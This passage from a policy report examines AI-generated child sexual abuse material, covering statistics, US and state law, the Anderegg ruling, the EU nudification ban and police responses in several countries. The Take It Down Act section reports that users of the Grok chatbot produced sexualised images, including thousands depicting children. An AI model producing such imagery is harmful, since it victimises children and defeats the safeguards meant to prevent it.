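The number of videos kept rising during 2025. The Japan Times (2025) reported that analysts had found 1,286 by the end of June. They found over 2,000 more in the second half of the year. They placed 65% of the year's videos in the most severe category under UK law.

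In October 2026, IWF announced that it had found 40% more AI-generated still images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the 2025 figure as 4,512 and reports that girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex. The comparison with 2025 makes growth since 2024 look steeper than it has been, because 2025 was a low year for still images. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the annual total will be about 80% higher than in 2024.

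IWF's figures depend on how much its analysts search and where. It acknowledges this about its video count, and adds that offenders may have moved from still images to video. IWF also campaigns for tighter rules on AI models, and its announcements feature the most dramatic percentages, such as a rise of over 26,000% in the number of videos, from a base of 13. AI material remains a small part of the CSAM its analysts handle.

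### Which growth is well supported

The evidence is strongest for the growth in realistic AI video. Analysts examined the videos directly, and a change in where they searched is unlikely to explain a rise from 13 videos to 3,443. They also saw the videos become much more realistic during 2025, an observation that doesn't depend on how many they found.

The trend in still images is less certain, since the count fell by about a third in 2025 before rising again. Analysts at hotlines around the world are also labelling more files as AI-generated or "virtual", but Childlight's *Into the Light Index* (Stevenson, Krzeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) suggests that greater skill at recognising AI material may account for some of that increase.

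Altered images of real children also seem to be increasing. Report Remove, a British service through which children can ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Children make these reports themselves, so the figures do not depend on how technology companies fill in forms. However, CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that some of the fakes may have been made with ordinary image editing rather than AI. Reports may also have risen because more children have heard of the service.

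Judging by the CyberTipline series, criminal use of AI has probably grown, but nobody can say by how much, because companies were also changing what they looked for and reported. In January 2026, after learning what Amazon's reports contained, Pfefferkorn went too far in concluding that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM. Two months later, NCMEC published the breakdown with 182,000 reports of people using or trying to use AI on abuse material, more than double the total number of AI-linked reports in 2024.

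NCMEC's staff also classify files themselves, so their count depends less on companies' labels. They classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and the end of 2025, while companies marked only about 11,000. Even if all 158,000 had arrived in 2025, they would have been about 1% of the files NCMEC labelled that year. This fits IWF's finding that AI material is a small share of the whole, though NCMEC's staff will have missed some of the most realistic fakes.

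Figures for 2026 may be hard to compare with earlier ones. NCMEC told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) that Amazon and other companies had significantly improved their reports, and Amazon says it has greatly reduced its false positives. The count of AI-linked reports could therefore fall because companies make fewer mistakes, or rise because they detect more, without any change in the amount of abuse.

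## What has been done in response?

Since 2024, governments have responded to AI-enabled crime mostly with laws on sexual imagery and with AI tools for the police. The published results are mainly arrests and hours of work saved. No government appears to have shown that any of these measures reduced crime.

Because the DHS report's recommendations are unknown, it is impossible to say whether anyone followed them. Nothing connects the measures below to the report.

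### How US law treats AI-generated CSAM

The federal law that applies depends on whether an image shows a real child. If the child is identifiable, prosecutors can use the ordinary child pornography statutes, according to *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, an August 2026 survey from the National Association of Attorneys General. For an invented child, they rely on section 1466A of the federal criminal code, a 2003 provision against obscene images of minors. Material is obscene, roughly, if it appeals to lust, is patently offensive by community standards and has no serious artistic, scientific or other value.

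The leading case began in October 2023, when Meta told the CyberTipline that an Instagram user had sent images that looked AI-generated to a minor. Police linked the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer. Prosecutors allege that he used the image generator Stable Diffusion on a personal laptop to make hundreds of sexual images of children who did not exist. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with sending them to a minor.

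In *United States v. Anderegg*, the trial judge dismissed the possession charge, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision on 25 August 2026. Lee (2026) wrote for the court that Supreme Court precedent required this result. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled that the government cannot punish people merely for having obscene material at home. In 1990 it made an exception for images of real children, because a ban protects those children by shrinking the market. In 2002 it struck down a ban on "virtual" CSAM, because making such images involves no child.

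The ban that the Supreme Court struck down, which Congress had passed in 1996, also covered images that were not obscene, so the government argued that the 2002 ruling did not protect Anderegg. But the judges found that the Supreme Court had already rejected each of the government's reasons for punishing possession. The full opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), covers four of them:

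- **Offenders could use the images to groom children.** The Supreme Court had said that the government can't ban speech because it might lead to a crime at some indefinite time.
- **The images could normalise abuse.** The Supreme Court had asked for a much stronger and more direct link to actual abuse.
- **A ban would shrink the market for real CSAM.** The Supreme Court had found this implausible, because if fakes were just as good, few people would risk prison by abusing real children.
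- **Realistic fakes make it hard to prove that a real image is real.** The Supreme Court had said that the government can't suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

New evidence could strengthen the second argument, but the government offered none. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. One official study found that 43.9% of possession offenders had engaged in "aggravating conduct" before or during their offence, but this does not show that the images caused the conduct. The third argument may also deserve another look. AI images can now be nearly indistinguishable from real ones, but they remain a small share of the CSAM that analysts find, so they have not yet driven out real images.

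Technology has strengthened the fourth argument the most. In a separate opinion, Lee and one other judge asked the Supreme Court for new guidance. Two commentators at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, have also responded. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that AI-generated CSAM at scale warrants at least reconsidering the 2002 reasoning. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, wants the Supreme Court to clarify the rules.

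The ruling is narrow, and Anderegg still faces the charges of producing, distributing and sending the images. In January 2026 a Florida court refused to extend the same protection to a defendant named Yener, because police had found the images on a phone at a diner and in a storage unit rather than at home. The gap therefore mainly concerns people who keep wholly synthetic images at home and never share them. Police would struggle to find these people under any law, because companies can't report images to the CyberTipline if someone makes them on a laptop and never uploads them. Anderegg came to Meta's attention only because someone sent the images over Instagram.

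### New laws since 2024

The main new federal statute is the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025 after the House of Representatives passed it 409–2, according to The Media Line. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly share intimate images of real people without their consent, or to threaten to do so, even if the images are AI-generated. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a verified request from the victim, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this rule. The short deadline could push platforms to delete lawful images rather than check each complaint, though the requirement for a verified request offers some protection.

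The Act does not cover images of invented people, and victims can ask for removal only once an image is online. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group cited by NAAG, estimates that users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced three million sexualised images over eleven days in December 2025 and January 2026, including about 23,000 depicting children. Thirty-five state attorneys general then demanded stronger safeguards from xAI, Grok's developer. The new criminal penalties did not prevent this episode, though they may have deterred other people.

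Congress has been slower to change the law on wholly synthetic CSAM. The ENFORCE Act passed the Senate in December 2025 but was still awaiting action in the House in August 2026. In remarks published by GovInfo, its sponsor complained that people who make explicit AI images of minors get lighter penalties than similar offenders. Among other changes, the bill would make offenders under section 1466A register as sex offenders and remove the time limit for prosecuting them. This would affect people who make or share images, but it would not permit possession charges that the Constitution forbids. A second bill, which had not left committee by July 2026, would abolish a defence that no real child was involved. That looks hard to reconcile with the 2002 ruling.

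The states have moved faster. By July 2026 at least thirty had extended their child pornography laws to AI-generated material. Alabama's law covers images that are "virtually indistinguishable" from a real minor. Texas has criminalized using a child's image to train an AI system to produce CSAM, and Wyoming has banned the development of systems designed to produce it. The Texas and Wyoming laws allow police to act before anyone makes an image, if they can find out about the training. State laws face the same constitutional limits as federal ones, and the 1969 ruling concerned a Georgia statute.

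Federal law also makes it risky to test whether safeguards work. It contains no exemption for research, so a developer who checks whether a model will produce CSAM could commit a crime if it does. NAAG suggests a limited legal protection for such tests, like the Justice Department's policy of not prosecuting good-faith security researchers who break into computer systems. Even a well-meant test could create abusive images, but without testing, developers may learn about a weakness only when an offender exploits it.

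On 2 December 2026, the European Union began applying a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the ban is part of an amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, that came into force in July.

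The ban is too new for there to be evidence of its effects. It will likely be difficult to enforce because operators can move or rename their services. In a 2025 lawsuit in New Jersey, a 16-year-old alleges that classmates used the app ClothOff to make fake nudes from her Instagram photographs, and that its developer runs ten similar services. Still, the ban lets regulators act against the business, which may work better than pursuing each user, especially when the users are schoolchildren.

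Fraud and hacking have needed fewer new laws because they are illegal whatever tools the offender uses. In 2024 the US Justice Department promised to seek harsher sentences for crimes that involved AI, but by April 2025 its new leaders had neither confirmed nor dropped that policy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rising AI-Related Sophisticated Crimes May Invite More DOJ Focus* (2025). In that article, two lawyers reviewed the department's recent cases and described two prosecutions of executives for pretending that their companies used AI, but no American fraud or hacking prosecution in which the defendant had clearly used AI.

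### Police operations and tools

The best-known police action against AI-generated child sexual abuse material is Operation Cumberland, which Danish police led with support from Europol, the EU's police agency. In November 2024, Danish police arrested a Danish man who ran a website for such images. Users made a token payment for a password. On 26 February 2025, police in several countries simultaneously arrested people linked to the site. The BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse* reported 25 arrests, 272 identified suspects and 173 seized devices.

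The operation showed that police can trace the customers of such a site across borders, but not that this reduces supply, and the IWF found far more AI-generated videos over the rest of 2025. Many countries lacked laws against the material, which Europol said made the investigation exceptionally difficult. Some people question whether images with no real victim justify this much police work. Europol said the images still contribute to the sexualisation of children. A stronger reason, at least in practice, may be that investigators can't tell in advance which images are wholly synthetic.

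Gülen (2025), in *DHS uses AI to detect AI-generated child abuse material*, reported that the DHS Cyber Crimes Center, which investigates child exploitation, was experimenting with AI tools to distinguish synthetic images from those of real victims. If the tools worked, investigators could reach children in danger sooner, and prosecutors could more easily prove that an image was real. But DHS has not published error rates, and if a tool wrongly labelled a photograph as synthetic, police might overlook a child who needed help. Even images correctly labelled as synthetic often depict real children. It therefore seems safer to use the tools to decide which files to examine first than to justify closing a case.

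The FBI uses AI much more widely. Its director, Kash Patel, said it had more than 140 uses for AI by October 2026, according to Fox News' *FBI overhauls tech backbone to counter AI threats from foreign adversaries* (2026). One is sorting tips from the public at the bureau's National Threat Operations Center, which Patel says gets more tips than people could ever read. Patel also claimed that AI had helped prevent attacks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel credits AI with stopping attacks*. Testing that claim would require knowing what agents would have found without AI.

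Accounts differ on whether the FBI was using AI before Kash Patel arrived. In May 2026, Patel wrote that AI had "no role" at the bureau when he got there, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026). But in June 2024, The Washington Times (2024) quoted a senior official in the FBI's cyber division as saying that the bureau was already deploying AI. Most of the reported uses concern crime in general rather than criminals' use of AI. For example, in Axios' *How AI helped the FBI investigate the White House Correspondents' Dinner attack* (2026), a forensics company said that agents had used its AI platform to investigate an attempted assassination.

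### Britain's proposed AI Crime Taskforce

In March 2025 CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, published *AI and Serious Online Crime*. The researchers found that criminal use of AI was at an early stage but accelerating substantially, especially in financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing and romance scams. They concluded that British police lacked the tools to respond. Their main proposal was an AI Crime Taskforce inside the National Crime Agency, which handles serious and organised crime. According to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*, the taskforce would collect data from forces across the country on how criminals use AI, work with companies to make AI harder to misuse, and help police use AI against criminal networks.

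The researchers based their findings on four months of work, including interviews with officials, police and companies. This is a good way to learn what worries investigators, but it can't measure how fast crime is growing. A later study of cybercrime forums by Hughes and colleagues found that AI had given most criminals there little advantage up to the end of 2025. That weakens the case for urgency, at least for ordinary cybercrime, but collecting better data is still worthwhile because it would help to settle the disagreement.

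The National Crime Agency (NCA) promised to "closely examine" the recommendations, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency responds to AI crime warning*. There is no public sign that it set up the taskforce. It did help to pilot an Online Crime Centre for sharing data with private companies, according to its *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026*. The centre could help against AI-enabled fraud, but it is part of a general fraud strategy.

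On 10 June 2026 the British government launched a body similar to the taskforce. PoliceAI is a national centre with £75 million over three years, hosted by the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026), the centre's Policing AI Threat Hub will lead the police response to AI-enabled crime, including deepfake intimate images. PoliceAI also plans to give forces deepfake detection tools and training. The government plans to merge the NCA into a new National Police Service and move PoliceAI there too, according to RUSI's *Police.AI*, so the hub may eventually be in the same organisation as the NCA's investigators.

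Most of PoliceAI's early goals concern efficiency. The government's announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, describes a kidnapping case in which AI helped officers review 800 hours of footage in three hours, leading to an early guilty plea. It also predicts savings equal to 3,000 extra officers. These figures do not show whether AI-enabled crime is falling, and the government has published no target for reducing it.

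Police AI can also make mistakes or treat some groups unfairly. The government has promised independent tests for accuracy and bias, and a public register of the tools police forces use, with a first version due in autumn 2026. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *New AI centre to free up frontline time* adds that people will remain central to decisions. These safeguards are sensible, but their value will depend on whether police publish the test results and stop using tools that fail.

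### DHS since 2024

In June 2026 President Trump signed a law with a provision to help Homeland Security Investigations, part of DHS, hire more staff to investigate child exploitation, according to the Office of Senator John Cornyn's *Cornyn Provision to Combat Online Child Exploitation Signed into Law* (2026). The provision covers online child exploitation in general, and its effect will depend on how many people the agency recruits.

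It is unclear whether the AEP, the programme that probably produced the AI crime report, continued after 2024. Its parent office, I&A, probably continued for at least some time after that, since it had presented the 2025 Homeland Threat Assessment and DHS later drafted another.
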